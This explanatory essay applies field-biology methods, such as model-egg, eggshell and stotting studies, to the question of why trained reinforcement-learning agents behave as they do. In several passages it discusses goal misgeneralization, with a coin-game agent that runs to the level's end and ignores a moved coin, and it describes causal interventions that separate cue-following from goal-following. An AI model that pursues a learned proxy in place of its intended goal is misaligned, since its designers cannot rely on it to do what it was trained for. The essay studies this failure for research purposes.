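# Testing why trained AI agents behave as they do with the methods of field biology

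## What does it mean to ask what a trained behaviour is for?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts in an environment and receives a score, and a training procedure makes actions that led to high scores more likely. Researchers call the resulting programs agents, and agents often look purposeful. One agent learned a simple video game in which it starts at the left of each level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and scores by touching a coin. In level after level it runs right until it touches the coin, and an observer might say that it wants the coin.

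An observer who says that a trained agent "goes to the coin" may be right, but another description can fit the same movements. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, so "it runs right" fit equally well. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

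Saying that a trained agent "wants the coin" can mean that it runs right because running right earned points in training, that the sight of the coin guides its running, or that the agent has the coin as a goal of its own. One of these claims can be true without the others, and field biologists have had a long time to work out experiments that distinguish them. Much of their reasoning also applies to trained agents.

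### Policy, reward and distribution shift

At each step the agent receives an observation (in the coin game, the pixels on the screen) and takes an action. The rule that maps observations to actions is its policy. Here the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The reward is the score, formally a function $R: S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}$ that assigns a number to each combination of a state, the action the agent takes there and the state that follows. In the coin game, $R$ is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. Training runs the agent through many attempts at the game, called episodes, and changes the weights along the way.

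The reward shapes the agent's behaviour only during training. The trained coin agent receives only pixels as input, and it would behave exactly as before if someone switched off the scoring. So "it runs right to get the reward" is at best shorthand for a claim about how the agent was trained.

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained in and those it is later run in, such as a coin in a new place. Agents can fail under such a shift by becoming incompetent, so that they get stuck or fall into pits. The coin agent still handles the obstacles well but ends up in the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralization for this case, where an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. The agent is then pursuing a proxy, a feature or aim that went together with reward in training but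 may not do so elsewhere.

### Tinbergen's four questions

In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), separated four questions that one can ask about anything an animal does:

- Mechanism: what in the animal and its surroundings triggers and controls the behaviour now?
- Development: how did the behaviour arise during this individual's life?
- Function: what does the behaviour contribute to survival and reproduction?
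- Evolutionary history: from what earlier behaviour, in which ancestors, did it descend?

We can explain why a songbird sings in spring in four ways. Lengthening days changed its hormones, it heard adults sing when it was young, song attracts mates and keeps rivals away, and its ancestors already had simpler calls. All four explanations can be true, and none makes another unnecessary. Many arguments about why an animal does something turn out to be between people answering different questions.

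The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan proposed asking the same questions about machines. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that he gathered 22 colleagues from fields including robotics, anthropology and evolutionary biology for a paper in *Nature*, "Machine behaviour", which called for a new science of that name. *Concept 1*, a summary by Rahwan's research centre, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, applies the questions to machines. Machines have mechanisms that produce their behaviour, and they develop as information from the environment enters that behaviour. The counterpart of function is the behaviour's consequences, which make particular machines more or less common in particular environments. Machines also have a history, in which past environments and human decisions still influence what they do.

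This translation leaves unclear whether reinforcement learning belongs under development or function. On the centre's scheme, training looks like development, because it happens to one system and shapes that system's behaviour through experience. Function then concerns a larger scale, such as which products people keep using and copying. Yet the coin agent runs right because running right was rewarded, and that has the form of a functional explanation even if no second agent ever existed. "Function" can sensibly be used at both scales, as long as the writer says which one is meant. For experiments on a single trained policy, the relevant scale is training, and the question is which effect of the behaviour brought in reward and so kept the behaviour there.

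Others have since taken up parts of the programme. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces its chapter on the behaviour of language-model agents with Rahwan's proposal. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) catalogues what 13 copies of an agent with no stated objective did over 30 hours each, much as an ethologist would start with an unfamiliar species. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to perturb an agent's surroundings as well as observe and interpret its actions, because the same outcome can come from different behaviour. Two negotiators can win the same discount, for example, one by persuasion and the other by threats. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, judged that much of the research on the insides of networks had gone into circuits and comparatively little into what the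 behaviour is for.

### Reasons that nobody had in mind

Someone who asks what a behaviour is for may find a good reason for it and then wrongly assume that the performer acts for that reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discussed this mistake in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), using the example of the distraction display. When a predator approaches the nest, many ground-nesting birds flutter about as if they had a broken wing, which draws the predator away from the chicks. To plan this, the bird would have to think that the predator will soon find the chicks, would rather catch an adult, will try only if it believes the adult cannot fly, and would believe this if it saw a limp wing. Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. He thought it more likely that the bird feels a strong urge to do the broken-wing dance when a predator comes near.

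Dennett rejected only part of the talk of deception. He no longer credited the bird with the reasoning, but he still held that the dance exists, and that predators near the nest set it off, because it can fool them. In his words, "we pass the rationale from the individual to the evolving genotype". He called such a reason a free-floating rationale, which explains why a behaviour exists although nobody, including the performer, ever had it in mind.

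William Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, accepts nearly all of Dennett's argument but objects to the word "rationale". He says a rationale is a concept in the observer's head that corresponds to a pattern of interaction among bird, chicks and predator, and that saying it floats somewhere treats a description as a thing. Dennett's later defence, which Benzon quotes, was that free-floating rationales are no more ghostly than centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists. The dispute matters little to an experimenter, because both men agree that the pattern is real, and the pattern is what an experiment can disturb.

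The idea can also apply outside evolution. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records Dennett's view that even insect larvae are competent at tasks whose purpose they do not understand. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) applies the idea to learning agents. An agent may not know the rationale for its own behaviour, for example when it learned the behaviour rather than planned it. This could well be true of the coin agent.

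### Are such explanations only stories?

Four years before Dennett's paper, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had attacked this style of reasoning, which they called the adaptationist programme, in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). Its followers, they wrote, break an organism into separate traits and propose an adaptive story for each one. They admit no limit on perfection except trade-offs among competing demands, so even a trait that works badly counts as an adaptation. This makes the stories very hard to refute, because anyone whose first proposed demand fails can always add another. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists were accepting these stories because they sounded plausible.

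The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces that appear wherever a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. They are a by-product of the arches, but in St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted the spaces for the pictures. Trained agents can have by-products too. Imagine that the coin agent also hops on flat, empty ground. The game gives no penalty for a useless hop, beyond perhaps a slight delay, so the habit may have survived because nothing in training removed it. An observer could still say that the hopping is for avoiding enemies.

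Dennett accepted that this criticism identifies real pitfalls for careless practitioners, but he denied that it is a fundamental objection and compared it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's arguments against all talk of minds. In his view, a rationale must be justified by what it predicts. Many moths have spots on their wings that resemble eyes, and the supposed rationale is that these fool predators that hunt by sight. If so, moths whose only predators are bats should not be expected to have eye spots, and observation could show this prediction to be false.

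Dennett has the stronger argument in principle, but somebody must actually do the test. His moth example is an expectation, which he himself called obvious. The experiment must also consider Gould and Lewontin's alternatives from the start, because a result that fits the proposed rationale and a by-product explanation equally well supports neither over the other.

The claim that the coin agent's running right is for reaching the coin predicts that training would have produced an agent that runs left if the designers had put every coin at the left and started the agent at the right. The claim that the agent wants the coin predicts that the finished agent will follow the coin to a new place. The first prediction could be right and the second wrong, so they need separate experiments.

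### Rationale, cue and goal

Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, which then rear the cuckoo chick, usually at the expense of their own. Some host birds throw the foreign egg out. Selection kept this behaviour because it saves the host from raising a parasite, and that effect is the behaviour's *selected rationale*. The bird itself may respond to something much simpler, perhaps an egg whose spots differ from those on the others. The feature that the behaviour depends on when the bird performs it is the *controlling cue*. Whether the bird also has a *goal* is a separate question, and it need not have any idea of parasites. Field biologists could distinguish the cue from the rationale by changing the look of eggs while leaving out the parasite.

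| | Host bird that ejects an egg | Agent that runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Selected rationale | Ejecting saved hosts from raising a parasite | Running right led to the coin, the only source of reward |
| Controlling cue | Perhaps a difference in spotting | Apparently something other than the coin's position |
| Own goal | Perhaps a nest of matching eggs, perhaps none | Perhaps getting as far right as possible, perhaps none |

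The bottom row is the hardest to fill in, and people have long filled it too generously. Cherep and colleagues recall George Romanes, who studied animal minds in the nineteenth century by imagining what he would do in the animal's place. Lloyd Morgan replied that nobody should credit an animal with a higher faculty if a lower one would explain the behaviour. Cherep and colleagues also cite the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning against the opposite error of concluding that a capacity is missing because a test failed to find it.

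One way to make the question manageable is to ask only whether an agent moves as a goal-directed thing would. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that an agent produces. One treats the policy as an agent that pursues some reward function $R$, the other as a mere device $d$ that follows some fixed rule:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

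The $\eta$ terms are the prior probabilities of each reward function or device. If $p_{\rm agt}$ is larger on average in the new environment while the reward is low, the policy counts as pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, the estimated probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that kept going to where its target used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and floundered when its starting point moved.

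This test is useful but limited. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, and the result depends on which goals someone listed in advance. More importantly, the test measures only how the agent moves. An agent can score highly even if its network has no representation of a goal and no internal search for ways to reach one, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate such a search. In a weaker sense, "the agent's goal" means a target that summarises its behaviour well across situations. In a stronger sense, it means something inside the network that represents the target and guides action. Moving coins about gives evidence mainly for a goal in the weaker sense.

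### How far training resembles natural selection

Training is comparable to evolution because in both, differences in past success shape present behaviour without anything in the process having to foresee the result. Both can also produce agents that pursue a proxy for what the process favoured. Langosco and colleagues give the standard example, in which evolution favours genetic fitness but humans care mostly about things like food and love, and much less about how many descendants they have. They expect trained agents to learn proxies for similar reasons. A proxy may be easier to detect than the thing that earns the reward, or may occur more often and so give more frequent guidance.

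Natural selection and training work differently, however. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, inherit and leave different numbers of offspring. The kind of training used for the coin agent adjusts a single network. After each batch of play, the procedure computes a gradient, the direction in which to change all the weights to make better-scoring actions more likely, and takes a small step that way. It is therefore slightly inaccurate to say that training "selected" running right, since no rival left-running agents died out. The functional explanation still holds, because running right persists as a result of what it led to. But the same weights serve many behaviours at once, so a step that strengthens one can alter others as a side effect. There is therefore at least as much reason here as in animals to suspect that a behaviour is a by-product of the kind Gould and Lewontin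 described.

A researcher who studies a trained agent also has a large advantage over a field biologist, because the reward is written in the code and does not have to be estimated. But knowing the reward is not enough to establish the rationale for a behaviour. The code specifies which events scored, but not which effects of the behaviour brought those events about, and if two effects always earned the same reward together, there may be no single answer. In many systems, including the coin agent, the policy also learns with the help of a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic can learn its own proxy. In the coin game, it put a high value on the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible.

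Researchers can also repeat an agent's training. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents several times from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, and the same misdirected behaviour recurred, so it was not an accident of one run. Researchers can also change one feature of the training levels and train again. A biologist who wonders whether egg ejection would have arisen without cuckoos has to find a population of birds that never met them, if one exists, and those birds will also differ from the others in climate, food and ancestry.

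## How did field biologists test what a behaviour is for?

Biologists have done three kinds of experiment to find out what a behaviour is for. In a *cue test*, they change something the animal can perceive and record what it does. In a *consequence test*, they add or take away the behaviour, or something it leaves behind, and record how this affects the survival of the animal or its young. In a *removal test*, they look at the behaviour in the absence of the enemy, food or other factor thought to have made selection favour it. A cue test can show what the animal responds to, and a consequence test can show whether the behaviour does any good now. A removal test can come closest to showing why the behaviour exists, but its results are the hardest to interpret.

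### Model eggs in reed warbler nests

A female common cuckoo visits a reed warbler nest in the late afternoon, takes out one egg, lays one of her own and leaves within ten seconds. Her chick hatches before the warblers' eggs do and pushes them all out of the nest. In 1988 the zoologists Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke published experiments in which they played the part of the cuckoo at Wicken Fen, a wetland in eastern England. They made resin eggs with the size and weight of a real cuckoo egg and painted them in different patterns, which matched the eggs of cuckoos that specialise in different hosts:

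- plain pale blue, for cuckoos that use redstarts
- pale grey with a few brown speckles, for cuckoos that use pied wagtails
- pale green with heavy green speckling, for cuckoos that use reed warblers

The green egg resembles a reed warbler's own, so biologists call it mimetic and the other two non-mimetic. The researchers put one model into each nest while the warblers were laying and came back every other day. They scored the model as rejected if it disappeared or the birds deserted the clutch, and as accepted if the birds were still incubating it six days after the clutch was complete. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports that in 1985 and 1986 the warblers rejected 18 of 26 blue eggs and 13 of 16 grey ones, but only 1 of 25 green ones.

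Since all the models had the same size and weight, the birds must have been responding to how the eggs looked. Real cuckoos remove a host egg, so at some nests in 1985 the researchers removed one too, to check whether the number of eggs mattered. Removing an egg did not change how likely the warblers were to reject the model.

Timing and the sight of a cuckoo also affected whether warblers rejected an egg. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reports that they were more likely to reject even a mimetic egg if it arrived at dawn, when they lay their own, than in the afternoon, when they are more often away. They rejected every mimetic egg that appeared before they had started laying. After seeing a stuffed cuckoo at the nest, they rejected 9 of 23 mimetic eggs, or 39% (Davies gives a higher figure, 56%). So the controlling cue is something like an odd-looking egg, and an egg doesn't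 have to look as odd for a warbler to reject it once the bird has seen a cuckoo.

The same experiments also tested the cuckoo's behaviour. *The past, present and future of ‘cuckoos versus reed warblers’*, an essay on the 1988 work, presents it as a study of the adaptive value of the female cuckoo's behaviour at the nest. These were consequence tests of that behaviour, because the researchers delivered an egg at the wrong hour, or with a cuckoo in plain view, and measured whether the egg stayed in the nest. Eggs were more likely to stay when they were delivered in the afternoon and when the warblers had seen no cuckoo, which gives a reason for her to lay late and leave quickly.

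The plain blue egg differs from a reed warbler's egg in background colour and has no speckles, so the reed warbler results do not show which difference the birds noticed. To isolate the effect of spots, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows*, put white eggs into barn swallow nests on the Chinese island of Hainan. Some were plain and some had dark red spots from a marker pen, like the swallows' own. In both populations, the swallows rejected the spotted eggs less often (p = 0.023 and p = 0.049). Yan and colleagues also compared round models with egg-shaped ones, found no significant difference and concluded that shape is not a major cue. That conclusion seems weakly supported, because in one population the swallows did reject round eggs more often (p = 0.073), and each type of egg went into only 13 to 22 nests there, so the experiment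 could easily have missed a modest effect.

Putting model eggs in warbler nests cannot show whether warblers throw out blue eggs because cuckoos once made this worthwhile or for some other reason. Davies argues for the cuckoo explanation by comparing species. Some birds nest in holes that a cuckoo cannot enter, or feed their chicks seeds, which do not suit a young cuckoo. These birds show little or no rejection of odd eggs, whereas most of the cuckoo's regular European hosts do reject them. The dunnock, one of the cuckoo's favourite hosts in Britain, is an exception, because it accepts cuckoo eggs that look nothing like its own. Davies discusses whether hosts like this have not had time to evolve a defence or whether, for some of them, accepting the egg is better than rejecting it.

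### Broken shells beside gulls' eggs

After a black-headed gull's chick hatches, the parent picks up the empty shell, flies off with it and drops it some way from the nest. According to Stanford University's *Empty Shells*, this leaves the brood exposed for up to ten seconds, more than enough time for a flying predator to take a chick. If selection favoured such a risky trip, a shell left in the nest presumably does some harm. Its sharp edges might cut the chicks. It might slip over an unhatched egg and trap the chick inside, get in the way when the parent broods, or harbour mould and bacteria. Its white lining might also help a crow find the nest.

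Differences between species already suggested that black-headed gulls remove eggshells to protect their broods from predators. According to the captions of the University of Oxford's silent film about the project, *Eggshell removal in Black-headed Gull, Colour Silent Print, Tinbergen*, kittiwakes and Sandwich terns leave their shells where they are. Neither species relies much on camouflage. A kittiwake chick could presumably cut itself on a shell as easily as any other gull chick, so the risk of injury would not explain the difference.

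Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962), in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L*, tested the predator explanation in two steps. They first checked whether the eggs' own colouring hides them, because removing a conspicuous shell would achieve little if predators could find the eggs easily anyway. They laid out 82 naturally coloured eggs and 82 white ones in the dunes near Ravenglass, in north-west England. Carrion crows, herring gulls and other black-headed gulls took 14 of the natural eggs and 41 of the white ones.

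The paint itself may have affected this result. Tinbergen's group also compared gull eggs painted white with gull eggs painted khaki with dark speckles. According to *Field Experiments On the Adaptive Significance of Avian Eggshell Pigmentation*, predators showed no preference between the two, and the same was true of hens' eggs. Perhaps the khaki paint imitated the natural pattern poorly, or perhaps something else about painted eggs, such as their shine, attracted predators. The result for white eggs therefore does not prove by itself that natural colouring protects a brood.

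The experiment with shells avoids this problem because all the eggs had their natural colours. The researchers covered the eggs with a few straws and placed an empty shell about 10 cm from each egg in half the cases. Crows and herring gulls found 39 of the eggs with a shell and 13 of those without, even though the eggs with shells had slightly better cover, according to the Stanford University account. When the researchers then varied the distance, predators took 63 eggs with a shell 15 cm away, 48 at 100 cm and 32 at 200 cm. *Eggshell Removal in Shorebirds*, a student summary by Molly and Jennifer (2006), gives these results as 42%, 32% and 21%, which would fit 150 eggs at each distance.

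The researchers placed the shells themselves, either close to the eggs or far away, and compared what predators did, so the test did not depend on any gull removing a shell. The effect of distance suggests that a gull gains something by carrying the shell a metre and more by carrying it two. The test does not rule out sharp edges or mould, which could be additional reasons for getting rid of shells. It also measures what predators do now to eggs with no parent beside them. The conclusion that selection kept shell removal *because* it protects broods therefore assumes that predators hunted in much the same way in the gulls' past, which seems reasonable here.

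In the same project, Tinbergen and colleagues tested which cues prompt gulls to remove objects, and the cues were much broader than protecting the brood would require. Gulls remove all sorts of strange objects from well before the first egg until about a week after hatching, so for part of that time they have no brood to protect. They removed khaki and white dummy shells most readily and green ones hardly at all. The paper's abstract reports that shape also had an effect. Gulls removed real shells more readily than cylindrical rings of the same colour, and rings more readily than angled strips. This conflicts with the Stanford account, which concludes that colour was crucial and shape was not.

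The gulls also have to avoid throwing out an egg or a chick. When the researchers emptied an egg through a small hole, leaving it looking whole, gulls rolled it back into the nest. When they added a thin flange of shell, a gull hesitated between rolling the egg in and carrying it off. Gulls nibbled at a broken shell containing a piece of lead about as heavy as a chick, but did not remove it. A thin edge seems to trigger removal, and weight seems to inhibit it. With these two rules, a gull can dispose of empty shells and spare a half-hatched chick without knowing what a crow can see.

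A gull may wait a couple of hours before removing its eggshells, which seemed to count against the predator explanation. If shells are so dangerous, it should remove them at once, as oystercatchers and ringed plovers do. Tinbergen and colleagues replied that other gulls in the colony eat newly hatched chicks while they are still wet, so a parent does better to stay until the chicks are dry. Gould and Lewontin would later object to this sort of argument, in which a biologist accounts for an observation that doesn't fit by adding a competing demand on the animal. But Tinbergen and colleagues had evidence that neighbours prey selectively on wet chicks, and the species that remove shells sooner do not nest in colonies.

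### The disappearing cuckoos of Wicken Fen

Most of the cuckoos at Wicken Fen disappeared without anyone removing them. Brooke, Davies and Noble (1998), in *Rapid decline of host defences in response to reduced cuckoo parasitism*, report that cuckoos laid in 26% of reed warbler nests in 1985 but in only 2 to 6% from 1995 to 1997. Over those twelve years, the share of nests where warblers rejected model eggs that didn't look like their own fell from 75% to 25%. Thorogood and Davies repeated the experiment in 2012, when the rate of parasitism had fallen to 1%.

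| Years | Non-mimetic eggs rejected | Mimetic eggs rejected | Mimetic eggs rejected after a model cuckoo at the nest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 31 of 42 (74%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| 1997 | 32 of 126 (25%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 2012 | 11 of 59 (19%) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The middle column is a control. If the warblers had started to desert their nests less often for reasons unrelated to odd eggs, rejection of mimetic eggs should have fallen too, and it did not. The share of pairs that mobbed a model of an adult cuckoo also fell, from 90% to 38%. Their response to jays, which rob nests, and to sparrowhawks, which kill adults, hardly changed, so the birds had not become less aggressive in general.

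Brooke and colleagues thought that the birds rejected fewer eggs because they were adjusting their behaviour to the risk, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. Evolution could also have caused a decline, if rejecters left fewer descendants than accepters once the cuckoos had gone. But when the researchers put the figures into a genetic model of host defences, the decline was too rapid to reflect only genetic change.

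Other evidence supports them. Individual warblers do adjust their defences. In the 1980s they were readier to reject eggs after seeing a cuckoo, and in a separate experiment about 30% more pairs mobbed a cuckoo after watching their neighbours mob one. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* compares two Welsh sites without cuckoos, a site where cuckoos were often nearby but did not lay in warbler nests, and Wicken Fen. Rejection was more frequent where the birds had more contact with cuckoos, which matches the pattern between years. Warblers breed on average 47 km from where they hatched, and this mixing makes it hard for the population at each site to evolve its own inherited level of rejection.

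Thorogood and Davies add that the change over three decades is no larger than the differences within one year between warblers that nest at times of higher and lower risk. This argument is weaker than the others, because when they restricted the analysis of egg rejection to 1985 and 1986, the relation with risk had a similar slope but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). The case for plasticity is still strong, mainly because of the speed of the change and the experiments on individual birds.

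Plasticity also makes sense in view of what rejection costs. Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik worked this out for mimetic eggs, where mistakes are common. An accepter has four eggs to raise if no cuckoo comes and loses everything if one does. A rejecter picks out the wrong egg 30% of the time. In a parasitised nest it is left with 2.5 of its own eggs when it chooses correctly and with nothing when it does not, or $0.7 \times 2.5 = 1.75$ on average. In an unparasitised nest a mistake costs it 1.2 eggs, so that it averages $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 2.8 \approx 3.6$. If $p$ is the chance that a cuckoo lays in the nest, rejecting pays when

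$$1.75\,p + 3.6\,(1-p) > 4\,(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 19%. Parasitism at Wicken Fen was above that level in 1985 and has been well below it since the 1990s. A bird that always rejected, or always accepted, would have done badly in one period or the other.

If this is right, the warblers of 2012 probably had much the same inherited tendencies as those of 1985 but had met fewer cuckoos. The apparent removal test was then largely a cue test, because cuckoos are both a source of selection on warblers and something that warblers see. The results still support the cuckoo explanation, because the warblers' defence faded when cuckoos became rare and their response to hawks and jays did not, as expected if the defence is against cuckoos and has drawbacks.

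When cuckoos are absent for longer, their hosts have more time to evolve. In Africa, cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of village weavers. David Lahti studied weavers that people had introduced to islands without these cuckoos. Thorogood and Davies cite his work as evidence that when parasitism declines, the eggs of different females can come to look more alike within a few decades, which makes a foreign egg harder to spot. The birds can therefore reject fewer foreign eggs because their own eggs have evolved, even if they are as good at recognising eggs as before.

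### A defence against cuckoos or against other thrushes?

Cuckoos lay in the nests of other species, but females of many bird species also sometimes lay in the nest of a neighbour of their own species. If this is common enough, selection could favour hosts that spot a neighbour's egg, and a bird that can do so will also notice most cuckoo eggs. Its rejection of cuckoo eggs would then be a by-product.

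Samas, Hauber and colleagues (2014), in *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism*, tested why blackbirds and song thrushes reject foreign eggs. The behaviour could be a defence against cuckoos, but that is puzzling because cuckoo chicks do not survive in these birds' nests. It could also be a defence against neighbours of the same species that lay eggs in their nests. People took both species to New Zealand in the nineteenth century but did not take the common cuckoo. Both species also breed there at more than twice their density in the Czech Republic, which increases the risk from neighbours. If the behaviour is a defence against cuckoos, the birds should reject fewer cuckoo-like eggs in New Zealand. If it is a defence against neighbours, they should reject more eggs of their own species there.

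The researchers ran the test at 1,057 nests in Czech forests with cuckoos, Czech towns without them, and New Zealand. They put a blue or a spotted cuckoo-like model egg, or a real egg from another nest of the same species, in every nest except the controls.

Neither blackbirds nor song thrushes rejected cuckoo-like eggs more often where cuckoos lived, and blackbirds rejected them most often in the cuckoo-free Czech towns. Both species rejected roughly 20 to 40% of eggs of their own species. They did so more often in New Zealand, although the difference was statistically significant only in blackbirds (p = 0.02, against 0.09 in song thrushes). Samas and colleagues concluded that thrushes evolved egg rejection as a defence against other thrushes.

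The best evidence for the own-species explanation is probably that thrushes reject thrush eggs at all. No known cuckoo egg closely resembles a thrush egg, so cuckoos alone would not have made it useful to tell one thrush egg from another. The other evidence is more mixed. If crowding is what matters, birds in New Zealand should also have rejected thrush eggs sooner, and they did not. The researchers found no natural case of a blackbird laying in another blackbird's nest in New Zealand, where the defence was strongest, though they argue that their method misses many cases and that a strong defence would make such laying rare. New Zealand also differs from the Czech Republic in more than cuckoos and crowding. Rejection of cuckoo-like eggs has survived for 150 years without cuckoos, but cuckoos may still have contributed to its origin, since a defence that does little harm can outlast its cause.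 The own-species explanation is the better of the two, but the evidence falls some way short of proof.

Samas and colleagues also point out that starlings, house sparrows and several gulls and terns can reject foreign eggs although cuckoos do not parasitise them successfully, which weakens Davies's comparison between species. For reed warblers, however, the own-species explanation fits the evidence less well. They seldom reject eggs that look like their own. Their rejection of odd eggs also fell as cuckoos declined, while the number of reed warblers on the fen, and so presumably the risk of neighbours laying in their nests, stayed about the same.

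### Stotting gazelles

Some behaviour is hard to test by experiment because there is very little the experimenter can change. For example, Thomson's gazelles that have noticed a predator often stot, bouncing along on stiff legs with all four feet off the ground at once. This seems to waste time when a cheetah is near. A stotting gazelle might be warning other gazelles, confusing the predator or drawing it away from a fawn. It might also be showing the predator that it has been seen, or that the gazelle is too fit to be worth chasing.

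It is hard to make a wild gazelle stot or to stop it from stotting. So in 1986 Tim Caro, who studied gazelles and cheetahs in the Serengeti, worked out what each explanation predicts and compared the predictions with what he saw. For example, if gazelles stotted to warn other gazelles, they should not stot when alone, but they do. Cheetahs also gave up more often when the gazelle they were hunting stotted. This fits the explanation that stotting signals to a cheetah that it has been seen, because a cheetah depends on getting close before it is noticed.

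Clare FitzGibbon and John Fanshawe watched African wild dogs, which run their prey down over long distances and are hindered less by being seen. In 1988 they reported that the dogs tended to chase gazelles that stotted at lower rates, and that gazelles that escaped had been more likely to stot than those the dogs killed. Gazelles also stotted less in the dry season, when food is poor. FitzGibbon and Fanshawe concluded that stotting signals to wild dogs how fit a gazelle is. This is plausible, but weak gazelles may both stot less and run worse, and the dogs could be judging them by their running. An experiment that changed the stotting without changing the running would show which explanation is right, but it may not be feasible. Together, the two studies also suggest that stotting may bring different benefits against different predators, and so may not have a single function.

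### Counterparts for trained agents

Researchers can run all of these tests on trained agents, usually with better control. They can change an agent's surroundings after training, which is a *test-time intervention*, or change the reward or the training environments and train again, which is a *training-time intervention*. Brooke and colleagues had to argue from the speed of the decline that their warblers were adjusting and had not evolved. With a trained policy, researchers can hold the weights fixed, so if the behaviour changes when the surroundings change, the policy must be responding to a cue rather than changing through further training.

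| Experiment | What changes | What researchers measure | What it can show | Counterpart for a trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue test (model eggs) | Something the animal perceives | Whether it performs the behaviour | The controlling cue | Move or disguise the coin after training and record where the agent goes |
| Consequence test (shells near eggs) | The behaviour or what it leaves behind | Survival | Whether the behaviour brings the supposed benefit now | Block or force an action in the training levels and compare the reward |
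| Removal test (fewer or no cuckoos) | Presence of the supposed source of selection | Whether the behaviour persists | Whether the behaviour depends on that source, through either plasticity or selection | Take away the supposed source of reward and train again, from scratch or further |
| Comparison of predictions (stotting) | Nothing | Which predictions hold | Which explanations fit badly | Compare rival explanations against recordings of the agent's play |

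## Why is watching an agent not enough to explain it?

The wild dogs that hunted gazelles may have been judging either the stotting or the running, since both depend on a gazelle's condition. Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor influences two things, so they vary together and an observer cannot easily tell which one matters. Some weak gazelles presumably stot well, so a patient observer might eventually separate the two. With a trained agent, two features may occur together in every episode, and then watching more episodes will not separate them.

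*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a report from the AI company DeepMind, gives a small example. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, and a pill that gives reward lies at the left or right end of the crossbar. The floor is always grass when the pill is on one side and sand when it is on the other. An agent that collects the pill every time may be going to the pill, or it may have learned to turn left on one floor and right on the other.

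| | Pill at the left end | Pill at the right end |
|---|---|---|
| Left floor | Observed: either kind of agent goes left | Never observed: a pill-follower would go right, a floor-follower left |
| Right floor | Never observed: a pill-follower would go left, a floor-follower right | Observed: either kind of agent goes right |

The two kinds of agent differ only in the cells that never occur, so a thousand more episodes would only add entries to the same two cells on the diagonal. Statistical correction does not help either, because it compares cases with the same floor but different pill positions, and there are none. In the coin game, the coin was likewise always at the right-hand end of the level.

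### Moving the pill and changing the floor

A causal diagram of the maze has four variables: the pill's location $R$, the floor type $F$, the end of the maze $T$ that the agent reaches, and a hidden factor $C$ that makes the floor match the pill. Arrows run from $C$ to both $R$ and $F$. The analyst wants to know whether there is an arrow from $R$ to $T$, from $F$ to $T$, or both. If the agent follows only the floor, $R$ and $T$ will still agree in every episode, because $C$ affects $R$ directly and $T$ through $F$.

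An intervention sets a variable by the experimenter's own choice and so cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. The usual notation for placing the pill on the left is $\mathrm{do}(R=l)$. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is the left floor, and let $q_2$ be the same probability on the right floor. Compare how often the agent goes left when someone merely sees the pill on the left with how often it does so when someone puts the pill there:

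$$P(T=l \mid R=l) = 1 \times q_1 + 0 \times q_2$$

$$P(T=l \mid \mathrm{do}(R=l)) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_2$$

The observer's and the experimenter's answers differ only in their weights, which are the chances of meeting each floor. For an observer, a pill on the left always comes with the left floor, so the answer depends only on $q_1$, from the top left cell of the table. When an experimenter places the pill, each floor occurs about half the time, so the answer also depends on $q_2$, from the bottom left cell, which observation never fills.

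Déletang and colleagues ran experiments to fill the empty cells. They trained agent A only on the two matching mazes and agent B on all four combinations. They then switched the pill's position at random in some runs and changed the floor at random in others, estimating each probability from 1,000 runs.

| Situation | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill seen on the left | Goes left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
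| Pill seen on the right | Goes right | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Pill placed on the left | Goes left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Pill placed on the right | Goes right | 47.3% | 99.6% |
| Left floor laid | Goes left | 99.6% | 51.5% |
| Right floor laid | Goes right | 98.7% | 49.7% |

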